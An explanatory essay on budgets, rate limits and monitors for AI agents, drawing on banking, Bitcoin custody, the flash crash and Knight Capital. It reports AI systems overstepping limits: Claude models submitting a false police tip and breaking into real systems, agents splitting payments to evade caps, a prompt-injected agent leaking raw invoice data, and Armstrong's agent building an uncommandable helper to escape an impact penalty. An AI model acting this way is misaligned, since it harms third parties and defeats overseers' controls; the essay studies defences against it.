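Even a positive, proportional charge can fail when the harm isn't proportional. Suppose a company has three copies of a contract. Deleting the first two loses nothing, but deleting the third loses the contract. Each deletion adds 4 to the office agent's ledger, so a budget of 12 lets it delete all three. A higher weight for the last copy would prevent this, provided the software could recognise the copies. Raising the weight of every deletion would penalise people who were only removing duplicates.

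Bank regulators have faced a similar problem with risks that look negligible one at a time. For many years, banks measured risk by value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed in only a small share of cases, such as 5%. Suppose a loan has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk is $0, because a loss occurs less than 5% of the time. Two such independent loans have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $100. A bank could therefore leave this risk out of its figures by measuring the loans separately.

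Value at risk violates a principle that Rau-Bredow, writing on risk measures for banks, quotes as "a merger does not create extra risk". In its 2016 rules, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5% of cases, the expected shortfall is $80 for each of the two loans and about $103 for the pair. Adding the separate figures gives $160, which overstates the pair's risk but errs on the safe side. A ledger that used expected shortfall would charge honest users too much for many small, independent risks. But a cost weight set at the loss that only 5% of cases exceed, as in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing simulation, would be 0 for an action with a 4% chance of disaster.

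Other harms come from combining permitted actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads it to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name doesn't reveal that the report contains raw data. The office agent's ledger would charge the same amount for this report as for the correct one.

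Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. A new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, so the monitor can detect that the report contains raw invoice data and block the email. They tested it with two small language models on simulated office tasks. One model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs with attacks when the monitor could not block anything, and in 6 when it could. With blocking, the number of honest runs that model completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor depends heavily on its cumulative record. In a separate test, it detected 69 of 80 violations that arose from a combination of steps, but only 16 without that record.

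The monitor disrupts honest users' work more when its records of the agent's actions are incomplete. With such records, it blocked actions it could not assess, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its honest tasks.

Asking a person for approval helps only if that person can see the earlier steps. In a study of 80 volunteers, those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of forbidden requests. Those who also saw the original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts arranged to show the combined effect of the steps approved 24.2%. With only 20 people in each group, the last two figures could differ by chance. Volunteers who were shown the combined effect also approved fewer honest requests (85.8%) than those who saw only the short description (91.7%).

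### Limits that reset

A running total needs a period, and the simplest is a fixed window, in which the counter resets at set times, as *aiAuthZ*'s counters for each tool do. Suppose the office agent has 12 units a day and its counter resets at midnight. It can send three emails at 11:55 p.m. and three more at 12:05 a.m., using 24 units in ten minutes. A rolling window prevents this because it always counts the units used in the previous 24 hours.

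In *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026) compared fixed and rolling windows in software that approves withdrawals from a Bitcoin wallet. The budget was 100,000 satoshis (a thousandth of a bitcoin), and three payments of 49,000 arrived around the time when the fixed window reset. The fixed window let through all three, totaling 147,000 satoshis, while the rolling window let through two, totaling 98,000. They ran the test once for each set of rules on a private test network, so it demonstrates the arithmetic but not how often such payments would occur in practice. All three payments were honest, so the rolling window stayed within the budget by refusing a customer's valid withdrawal.

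The office agent's users would notice the same drawback. If it sent three emails at 5 p.m., a rolling window would stop it from sending another at 9 the next morning, while a counter that reset at midnight would not.

Cui and colleagues' software approves a payment with a charge of x only if

O + S + x ≤ B

where S is the total for payments that settled within the window and O is the total for payments it has approved but that haven't yet settled. Without O, an attacker could get many payments approved before any of them counted. The software also limits O by itself. In one test, with this limit at 60,000 satoshis, a second payment of 50,000 had to wait until the first had settled, even though the main budget had room for both.

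A rolling window doesn't stop a patient attacker. At 12 units a day, both kinds of window allow about 360 units in 30 days. Cui and colleagues also tested a mode in which approved payments count towards the limit permanently. This caps the total an attacker could ever take through the software, but honest customers use up the same allowance, so withdrawals eventually stop.

The software can also delay large payouts so that someone has time to recover the money, but this adds a new threshold, which can invite splitting. In the tests, a payout of 99,999 satoshis reached the customer in one block (a batch of transactions in Bitcoin's records), while a payout of 100,000 took three or seven blocks, depending on the setting. An attacker could avoid the delay by dividing a large payout into smaller ones, and only the running total would then limit the loss.

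### Looking for splits in payment records

A company can also search an agent's payments for signs of splitting. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested how well software does this. They generated artificial purchases by AI agents, using data on 1,647 services and 1,068 payments from a live system to make them realistic. The benchmark includes twenty kinds of fraud and rule-breaking. Each test case is a session, a series of actions by one agent. Each agent's payment limit is between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending.

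Srivastava and Paul tuned their detectors only on honest sessions, aiming to send no more than 10% of those sessions for review. In four of the twenty kinds, every payment follows the rules and only the overall pattern is suspicious.

| Pattern | Sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually increasing payments | 26 | 0.89 |
| Payments split to stay under a limit | 30 | 0.53 |
| Rotating payees | 27 | 0.00 |
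| Disguised services | 35 | 0.06 |
| Honest traffic | 1,821 | 0.065 |

The margin of error for each suspicious pattern is about 0.19, so the true detection rate for splitting could be from about a third to three quarters. The detectors did no better than chance on rotating payees and disguised services. They did well on gradual increases because they compared payments with the agent's own past spending. That comparison may not have helped with rotating payees because an agent can switch payees without changing how much it spends. A running total across all payees and services would count these payments without having to detect the pattern.

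Honest agents also make payments that resemble splitting. In the benchmark, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries result in paying twice. A series of similar payments may therefore just be the result of a bad connection. Tuning the detectors to send 20% of honest sessions for review raised the share of all attacks they caught from 44% to 69%, but would also mean checking about twice as many honest users.

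The value of such a check depends on the size of the payment. The median payment in the live system was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. They estimate that the detectors start to pay for themselves at a median payment of about $0.05, so checking refunds of several hundred dollars is affordable. However, real attackers could adapt to the detectors, unlike those in the benchmark, which follow fixed patterns.

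Reviewing a random sample would take less work, but splitting can still lower the chance of review. Suppose a company gives each refund a 1% chance of review for every $20. A $1,200 refund then has a 60% chance of review. If an agent splits it into three $400 refunds, each has a 20% chance, and the chance that a person reviews at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. To remove this advantage, the company would have to make the three small refunds as likely to all avoid review as the single large one. The large refund avoids review 40% of the time, so each $400 refund should avoid it about 74% of the time, since 0.74³ is about 0.4. Honest customers with $400 refunds would then face a 26% chance of review instead of 20%.

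### Why the law on bank deposits looks at intent

US banks must report large cash deposits to the government. *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a legal guide, gives the threshold as $10,000 and says businesses must also report large cash payments. *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a law firm's explanation, gives the example of a man who does $12,000 of building work for a friend and asks for three cash payments of $4,000 so that he won't have to file a report. The total and each payment are ten times those in the refund example.

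Lowering the threshold to $3,000 would not solve the problem, because the friend could make five payments of $2,400, and banks and businesses would have to report many more honest transactions. The law therefore also makes it a crime, called structuring, to try to avoid a report. The statute, in govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids people to act "for the purpose of evading" the rules by causing a bank not to file a report. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop earns has committed no crime, but may have to explain the pattern to an investigator.

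The threat of prison can deter the person who gives an agent its instructions, but probably not the agent. But intent may sometimes be easier to find in an agent than in a person, because many agents write out their reasoning. Srivastava and Paul tested two detectors on a sentence in which an agent plans to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A language model acting as a judge gave it 0.95 out of 1 for suspicion. A widely used security scanner gave it 0, because it looks for attempts to manipulate a model, not for plans to evade a payment limit. Across 29 sessions in which agents planned some kind of evasion, detectors that read the agents' reasoning flagged 72%, while detectors that looked only at payments flagged none. The full dataset contained only 51 distinct reasoning texts, so real agents may be harder to catch. An agent may also split a payment without writing down why.

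*FinVault* (2026), a safety test for financial agents, treats splitting a large transfer to avoid a report as a failure. The agents in the Skilder test that issued $500 refunds without being asked may not have been trying to evade a limit, but only to give the customer something at once. If so, a rule against intentional evasion would not apply to them, but a running total would still count each refund regardless of the agent's reason.

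## What changes when several agents share the work?

An agent with a large task can start other agents and hand parts of the work to them. If each one starts with a full budget, the total grows in proportion to the number of agents. Suppose the office agent has 12 units and starts five helpers with 12 units each. Together the six agents have 72 units and can send 18 emails, although the employee meant to allow three. If each helper starts five helpers of its own, there are 31 agents with 372 units. Each agent stays within its own budget, so no single ledger shows the excess.

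Sessions and accounts multiply a limit in the same way. Suppose the employee has two accounts and opens three sessions on each, and in every session one parent agent works with five helpers. The employee is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The effect of a 12-unit limit depends on whose actions count towards it:

| A separate total of 12 for each | How many there are | Units available | Emails possible |
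|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 36 | 432 | 108 |
| Session | 6 | 72 | 18 |
| Account | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Principal | 1 | 12 | 3 |

Only the total for the principal limits what all the employee's agents can do together. It is also the crudest limit, since one busy session can use up the units that the other five need. An AI provider's cap on a customer's account has a related weakness. As Khan points out in *Token Budgets* (2026), the customer's own code can't bypass the cap, but the cap can't divide a session's budget among its agents or add up spending across several providers.

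A team of agents can exceed its limit by accident when helpers spend from a shared balance at the same moment. It can also exceed the limit through ordinary delegation, if nobody charges the helpers' actions to the parent agent, or through deliberate evasion, if someone registers extra identities. Better bookkeeping prevents the accidental overspending, but the evasion is much harder to stop.

### Dividing a budget among helpers

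The simplest remedy is to make the parent pay for its helpers out of its own budget:

c + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

Here c is what the parent spends itself, B₁ to Bₖ are the budgets it gives to its k helpers, and B is its own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every parent follows this rule, the whole team stays within the top agent's budget. A helper with no helpers of its own spends at most what it received, so a parent and its helpers together spend no more than the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top. Software can check a planned team against the rule before any agent starts work.

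Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, found no such rule in eight widely used agent frameworks, although all eight could limit how many steps an agent takes. They tested the rule on a team of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The allocations never added up to more than the parent's budget. But in one run, an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software could count a model call's tokens only after the call finished. Harm weights avoid this problem, since the software can look up an email's weight before the agent sends it.

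Dividing a budget in advance can waste it. If the office agent splits 12 units equally among itself and five helpers, each has 2 units and none can send an email, which costs 4. If three of the agents had 4 units each, they could send three emails. Ye and Tan reduce the waste by holding back 10–15% of the budget and returning each agent's unspent share to a common pool.

Units also need stricter handling than permissions. Two helpers can both hold permission to send email, but only one of them can spend the last 4 units. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the same units can be counted twice when two branches of a team share a helper. If both branches give a shared reviewer a reference to the same 4 units, software that adds the references together gives the reviewer 8.

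### The delegation race

Helpers can instead draw on one shared balance, which avoids the waste but risks accidental overspending. Khan reproduced this overspending with three helpers that shared a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each helper made one call to a language model. It estimated that the call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, but the true cost was 23.

1. The first helper reads the ledger, which stands at 0. Since 0 + 31 is below 60, it sends its request and waits for the reply.
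2. While it waits, the second and third helpers read the ledger. It still stands at 0, so both send their requests too.
3. The replies arrive, each helper records a cost of 23, and the ledger reaches 69.

Every check was correct when the helper made it. If the helpers had taken turns, the third would have found 46 on the ledger, added 31 and stopped. The problem is the delay between reading the balance and updating it.

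| Version | Budget | Helpers allowed to call | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, checked before the call and charged after it | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, estimate reserved before the call | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, written in another programming language and with a shorter prompt, reserved units from a shared balance and also never overspent. The versions that prevented overspending got less work done. With reservations, the first helper set aside 31 of the 60 units. The remaining 29 were too few for either of the other two helpers, so the software refused them outright. It could have fitted in a second call if it had made them wait. Dividing the 60 units in advance gave each helper 20, which was too few for any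 of them to start.

Khan ran the model with almost no randomness, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration repeated than to 30 independent trials. The careless version is also safe whenever the budget covers all the calls at once, as it would at 69 or 100, so a developer could test it with a generous budget and see no fault. In Khan's catalogue of 110 budget problems, 11 entries from six frameworks show the same pattern, although the two people who sorted the entries by cause often disagreed.

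Khan's remedy uses the programming language Rust, which can treat a budget as an object that only one helper may hold. If two helpers share it by mistake, the program won't compile. A correctly written lock in any language prevents the same overspending, but a developer has to remember to write one.

### Reserving before acting

The lock makes the check and the charge a single step that nothing can interrupt, which programmers call atomic. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, apply the idea to a cryptocurrency exchange. Prompted by the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, they wanted a limit that would hold even if an attacker controlled the software that requests payments. Before the exchange can sign a payment, a separate service checks that the charge fits the remaining budget. In the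 same step, it adds the charge to the total and marks the customer's instruction as used.

In one test, a service enforcing a budget of 100 units received 64 simultaneous requests for 20 units each. It approved five in each of 20 trials. In another test, an attacker who could forge customers' instructions submitted 100 payments of 10 units each, including fees. The service approved 10 payments with a budget of 100, 25 with a budget of 250 and 50 with a budget of 500. Every approved payment was fraudulent, so the budget limited the loss but didn't prevent it. Both tests used invented records on one computer.

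Software that reserves units for agents must decide when to give them back. Zhu and Wang describe a team that is allowed two payments, one by helper A and one by helper B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation gets lost. The software waits, assumes that A's payment failed and returns the unit, which B uses for a second payment. Then A's payment goes through, and the team has made three payments. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the software can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang keep the charge on the ledger until the payment system proves that the payment did not happen and no longer can, so the team permanently loses the unit if that proof never comes.

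Shared reservations also cause delays. Syed and colleagues warn that a single budget for the whole exchange forces every approval through one queue. Their checks took a median of 0.234 milliseconds, excluding network time and signing. If each approval locked the ledger for 50 milliseconds while messages crossed a network, the service could approve 20 actions a second, and the last of 100 helpers asking at once would wait five seconds.

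Giving each region its own share of the limit removes the queue, provided the shares add up to no more than the whole. Shares are also the only way to keep working when connections fail. Zhu and Wang prove that if two offices lose contact while one unit remains, they can't both be free to spend it. Each can safely spend only the share it received beforehand, and an office that has used up its share must stop, even if the other has plenty left.

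A shared ledger also concentrates power in whoever runs it, since they can halt every agent or raise every limit. An attacker who can keep refilling a small budget isn't limited by it. Syed and colleagues therefore want separate approval for refills and budget increases. Someone also has to decide how to divide the units among the agents. Khan had four helpers draw on one pool of five cents, first come, first served. The team stayed within the pool, but one helper made 11 calls and another made two.

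### Helpers outside the penalty

All these methods assume that the software can identify which agents belong to the team. This assumption is a more fundamental problem for impact measures, because an agent could escape an impact penalty by building a second agent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal for low-impact AI, showed this in early 2020.

His target was attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In Armstrong's *Appendix*, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters in the walls would let it jump anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Moving nearer to a teleporter makes that goal easier, so the robot is penalised for it. If the penalty is heavy enough,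 the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, and presses the blue button without gaining any power.

Now suppose the robot can build another robot from parts beside it. While it works, it remains two moves from a teleporter, so its own ability doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Once finished, it does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalises. The new robot walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This plan is better whenever building takes at least three fewer turns than walking.

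The penalty depends on what the first robot could do, and the first robot hasn't become more capable. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment, adds that the first robot escapes the penalty only if it gives up some control. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, its measured ability would rise and the penalty would apply. A penalty on gaining power can therefore favour helpers that nobody can command.

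Holtman had reached a more hopeful result with a different safety design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). His agent runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line under a helper that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both cost the same. One version of the agent was indifferent between them, but a version with an extra safety term avoided the helper that couldn't be stopped. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), he expected penalties that preserve flexibility to have a similar effect. This is compatible with Armstrong's analysis, in which a penalty on *losing* ability does favour helpers that stay under control, since an obedient helper preserves the agent's options. Armstrong reckons that helpers mostly defeat attainable utility preservation even with a plain inaction baseline, but that with this baseline they don't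 defeat relative reachability, which penalises only losses.

Turner replied under the first post that this was the main open problem in impact measurement. Another commenter thought the formula failed because it treats helpers and human bystanders alike. The commenter argued that people settle such questions with elaborate rules about responsibility, as when parents answer for a child who breaks a vase. Turner considered responsibility a distraction. Armstrong doubted that a formula could identify helpers at all, because a boulder rolled down the corridor might do the same job without making any choices that the formula could measure.

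Turner then revised the penalty to measure the agent's ability to pursue its real goal, so that the agent couldn't hide a useful gain. Armstrong found a way round this too. The agent designs the helper so that finishing it on time is no better than finishing it a turn late, which means no step in building it looks better than pausing. Turner accepted that this gap remained but expected someone to close it eventually.

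A ledger is simpler to apply than the formula because it doesn't require identifying agents. Every tool call only has to be charged to some budget, whoever or whatever makes it. If the office agent's helpers can send email only through the company's mail tool, and the tool charges the parent's budget, the number of helpers makes no difference. This works only if there is no other route to the mail system. If the agent can schedule a script on a server that has its own password, the script will send emails that no ledger records, much like Armstrong's boulder.

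### Extra identities

Keeping a ledger for each principal also requires knowing who the principals are. Zhu and Wang assume in their proofs that nobody can forge the identities that receive budgets. But a person can get five budgets without forging anything, by opening five accounts on a public service. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence or resources by appearing to be many.

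An agent gains from an extra identity whenever the budget that comes with it is worth more than the identity costs. Suppose a service gives every account 12 free units a day, and each unit is worth 50 cents to its user. A new account brings in $6 a day, so the agent recovers even a $20 joining fee within four days. To remove the gain, the service would have to charge each account at least $6 a day, but then honest users would gain nothing from their free units either.

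Economists have studied the same problem in auctions. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Many good auction rules are not false-name-proof. Suppose a company auctions two tokens, each permitting a unit of risk, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Ana and Ben each need both tokens, and the pair is worth 7 to Ana and 8 to Ben. If each bids under one name, Ben wins and pays 7.

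Ana could instead register as two bidders who each offer 6 for a single token. Their bids total 12, so they beat Ben. If either name were removed, Ben would win and receive a value of 8. Each name therefore pays 2, which is that 8 minus the other name's bid of 6. Ana gets both tokens for 4, and Ben, who valued them more, gets none.

A fixed price per token would be false-name-proof, because two tokens at 4 each cost 8 under any number of names. A free allowance or a discount on the first token would undo this, because an agent could claim it again under each new name. With a fixed price, the company also no longer learns from the bids how much the tokens are worth.

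The alternative is to verify identities and keep one total for each verified person or organisation. The service could require a passport or a company registration number, so that five accounts under one passport share 12 units. Somebody has to check the documents and store them safely, and honest users lose some privacy. People can still borrow or buy other people's identities, and a company can register subsidiaries. Verification is much easier for an employer whose staff use agents, because it issues all the agents' credentials.

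### When every principal stays within budget

Even perfect verification would not prevent harm that no single principal causes. Suppose 10,000 people each have an agent that manages their savings, and all the agents read the same rumour about a bank. Each agent moves its owner's $5,000 elsewhere. Every transfer is within its owner's budget and may well be in that owner's interest, but together the transfers take $50 million out of the bank within minutes. If the bank has only $30 million in cash, it can't pay everyone, even if the rumour was false. Agents that run on the same model may be especially likely to react to a rumour in the same way.

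Lowering each person's budget would help only if the new limit were below what people ordinarily need. With a limit of $3,000 each, the transfers would total exactly $30 million, but nobody could pay a $4,000 bill. The harm depends on the total, which only the bank can see.

The bank could therefore cap total withdrawals, much as Ethereum caps the work in each block no matter who sends the transactions. For instance, it could stop all withdrawals once customers have taken out $20 million in an hour. The cap works even if the bank doesn't know how many people are involved or whether any of them are using false names. But it also turns away customers who need their money that day, and if customers' agents know about the cap, each has a reason to withdraw early, before the others reach it.

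## Does slowing agents down give people time to step in?

A bank that stops all withdrawals after paying out $20 million in an hour gains time to find out what is going on. Most rate limits on agents have the same purpose. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take, or how much cost it may incur, per unit of time. It limits how fast damage builds up but, unlike a budget, doesn't limit the total, so somebody still has to stop the agent.

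The reasoning resembles a driver's stopping distance. A car keeps moving while the driver notices a danger and then while the brakes work, and it travels further in both stages if it is going faster. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes this comparison and adds that even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to react. For an agent, the reaction time T is the time people need to notice a problem plus the time they need to stop it. If the agent takes at most r actions a minute and each does at most h of harm, then

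harm before intervention ≤ r × h × T

For example, an agent might issue ten mistaken $50 refunds a minute. If its owners need 30 minutes to notice and stop it, they lose at most $15,000. At one refund a minute, they lose at most $1,500. But if nobody notices for 60 days, one refund a minute adds up to 86,400 refunds and $4.32 million. To keep the loss at $1,500 over those 60 days, the owners would have to limit the agent to one refund every two days, which would make it nearly useless.

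### When nobody notices

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it submitted a false tip about seeing someone in the area on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the detectives, but the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

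Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. An agent limited to one form an hour could have submitted 1,728 forms in that time. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anyone who based a table of cost weights on those instructions would probably have given the form a low weight.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the formula's terms, Anthropic set r to zero because it didn't know T.

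Slowing agents down might not have helped much in Anthropic's earlier incidents either. Fortune (2026) describes a research model that scanned about 9,000 targets during a cybersecurity test and then broke into a real company's application. At one scan a minute, the scanning would have taken more than six days, but none of the organisations affected by that summer's incidents noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so the extra days might have passed without anyone stepping in.

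### How rate limits work

A limit of "60 actions an hour" can apply to a fixed or a rolling window. With a fixed window, the count resets at set times, so an agent can take 60 actions just before a reset and 60 more just after it, like the office agent's emails on either side of midnight. A rolling window counts the actions taken in the past hour, so the agent can never take more than 60 in any hour, though it can still take them all at once.

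A token bucket controls bursts separately from the long-run rate. (These tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with the text a model reads.) The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action removes one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In any t minutes, it can take at most b + rt actions. The bound on harm then becomes

harm before intervention ≤ (b + rT) × h

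With $50 of harm per action and a reaction time of 30 minutes, four limits with the same long-run rate give quite different results:

| Limit | Largest burst | Most actions in 30 minutes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 an hour | 120 | 120 | $6,000 |
| Rolling window, 60 an hour | 60 | 60 | $3,000 |
| Bucket of 10 tokens, refilled at one a minute | 10 | 40 | $2,000 |
| At least one minute between actions | 1 | 31 | $1,550 |

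(The last figure is $50 higher than the simple formula gives because an action can fall at both the start and the end of the half-hour.) Over 60 days, all four limits allow about 86,400 actions, so the choice among them matters only if people react fairly quickly. Bursts can also be useful. An agent that receives 20 receipts at 9 a.m. could file them at once with a bucket of 20 tokens, but would need 19 minutes if it had to wait a minute between filings.

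GitHub, a service where developers store and share code, sets several kinds of limit on agents that run in automated workflows. In an example from GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, each user can start five runs an hour. The software also waits 10 seconds between assigning tasks to agents and 5 seconds between starting workflows, and nobody can turn these delays off. The delays help spread the load on GitHub's computers, but a person could hardly read an assignment in 10 seconds, let alone decide whether to cancel it.

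The limit on runs is a poor guide to harm, because a single run can last up to 20 minutes by default and may include many actions. The limit also exempts anyone with permission to change the code, unless the workflow's designer decides otherwise.

A weighted rate limit is closer to a harm budget. If the office agent had a bucket of 12 units that refilled at 4 units an hour, it could send three emails at once and one more each hour after that, with no limit on reading. A limit of 12 calls an hour would allow 12 deletions but would stop the agent from reading a thirteenth receipt. If no action does more than k of harm per unit of weight, the harm before intervention is at most k(b + rT), where r is now in units per minute. As with a budget, one action with too low a weight weakens this bound.

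### Does the speed of AI itself remove human control?

Some people worry that AI in general will move too fast for anyone to steer it. AI Impacts lays out the argument in four steps. AI may change technology and society very quickly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so they have less control when changes come faster. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them. A future that people don't help to choose is likely to be bad for them.

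Limits on agents' actions address only a small part of the worry that AI systems act much faster than the people they replace. A company that limits its office agent to one email an hour does not slow the development of new AI systems, or of weapons that AI might help invent. AI Impacts quotes Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 about the time between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable systems. If that time is short, researchers and governments will have little chance to act on the warnings.

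AI Impacts also lists objections. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. The argument seems to apply to so many technologies that it may not help to identify the dangerous ones. The destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so predicting it should require strong evidence. It is unclear how much a civilisation's survival depends on deliberate steering. AI will also probably help people to detect and respond to risks faster.

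That last objection matters most for rate limits, because faster detection shortens the reaction time, T. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For attempts the classifier detects, T is effectively zero, so the agent's speed hardly matters.

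But an automated search can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, one of them in January 2026. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 records of the models' work, but it left out the records that contained the January case, which the company found only in August. AI can therefore cut the reaction time to almost nothing for some problems and leave it at seven months for others. A rate limit is most useful for problems that automated detection misses but people notice soon.

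### Five seconds in the flash crash

Financial markets have long relied on programs that trade faster than people can follow. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was already down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. It then fell another 573 points, or 5.5%, in five minutes. Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates US futures markets, described in *Crash Cart* how one firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion when buyers were already scarce. Within minutes, traders had spread the disruption to other markets.

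The contracts were E-mini futures, whose value follows a US share index. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in them for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't carry any out. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers showed more interest and prices steadied. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising.

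Nobody can work out what is wrong with a market in five seconds, but the pause may have helped by interrupting a chain reaction. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price and trigger more sales, which the safeguard was meant to prevent. The timing fits this explanation, though a single episode can't show that prices would have kept falling without the pause. For agents that react to one another, a pause may be worth having even when it is too short for people to step in.

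Speed wasn't the whole problem, either. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on detailed trading records, reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs hold shares or contracts only briefly, behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. It also reports a survey in which more than 80% of US financial advisers mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading.

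Later that month, the exchanges proposed a longer safeguard for individual stocks, which the SEC described as a five-minute pause that would apply across the whole market. A pause of that length gives people some time to look at what is happening, and applying it everywhere prevents traders from moving to another exchange.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its staff could not stop a faulty program quickly enough. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. A Knight program called SMARS divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of SMARS had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested the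 old code again. On August 1, 2012, a mistake in installing new software reactivated the old code on one of eight servers. Without the counter, that server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 89,000 a minute, and Knight lost an average of $115 on each trade. If Knight had limited SMARS to 1,000 trades a minute and taken just as long to react, the same average loss would have come to about $5.2 million. The loss might have been even lower, because fewer trades would have moved prices less. But SMARS normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a limit that low could have crippled Knight's normal business.

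Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

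The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have been far more effective than any rate limit that would have let Knight carry on its ordinary business.

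An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required such stops. Brokers had to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset financial limit. They also had to block orders that were too large, had unreasonable prices or looked like duplicates, whether individually or over a short period. An agent's designer could likewise combine a budget, a per-action limit and a rate limit. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but in its review it hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

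The staff also needed to know how to stop the program. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old code there too and made the losses worse. People can usually react much faster if they can disconnect an agent without first understanding the fault.

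### Where the argument breaks down

A rate limit can't prevent harm from a single action. If the office agent deletes the only copy of a contract, making it wait an hour before the next deletion doesn't help. Damage may also continue after the agent has stopped. In another of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, according to Fortune, a software package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. A limit on the agent's actions would not have limited the number of installations.

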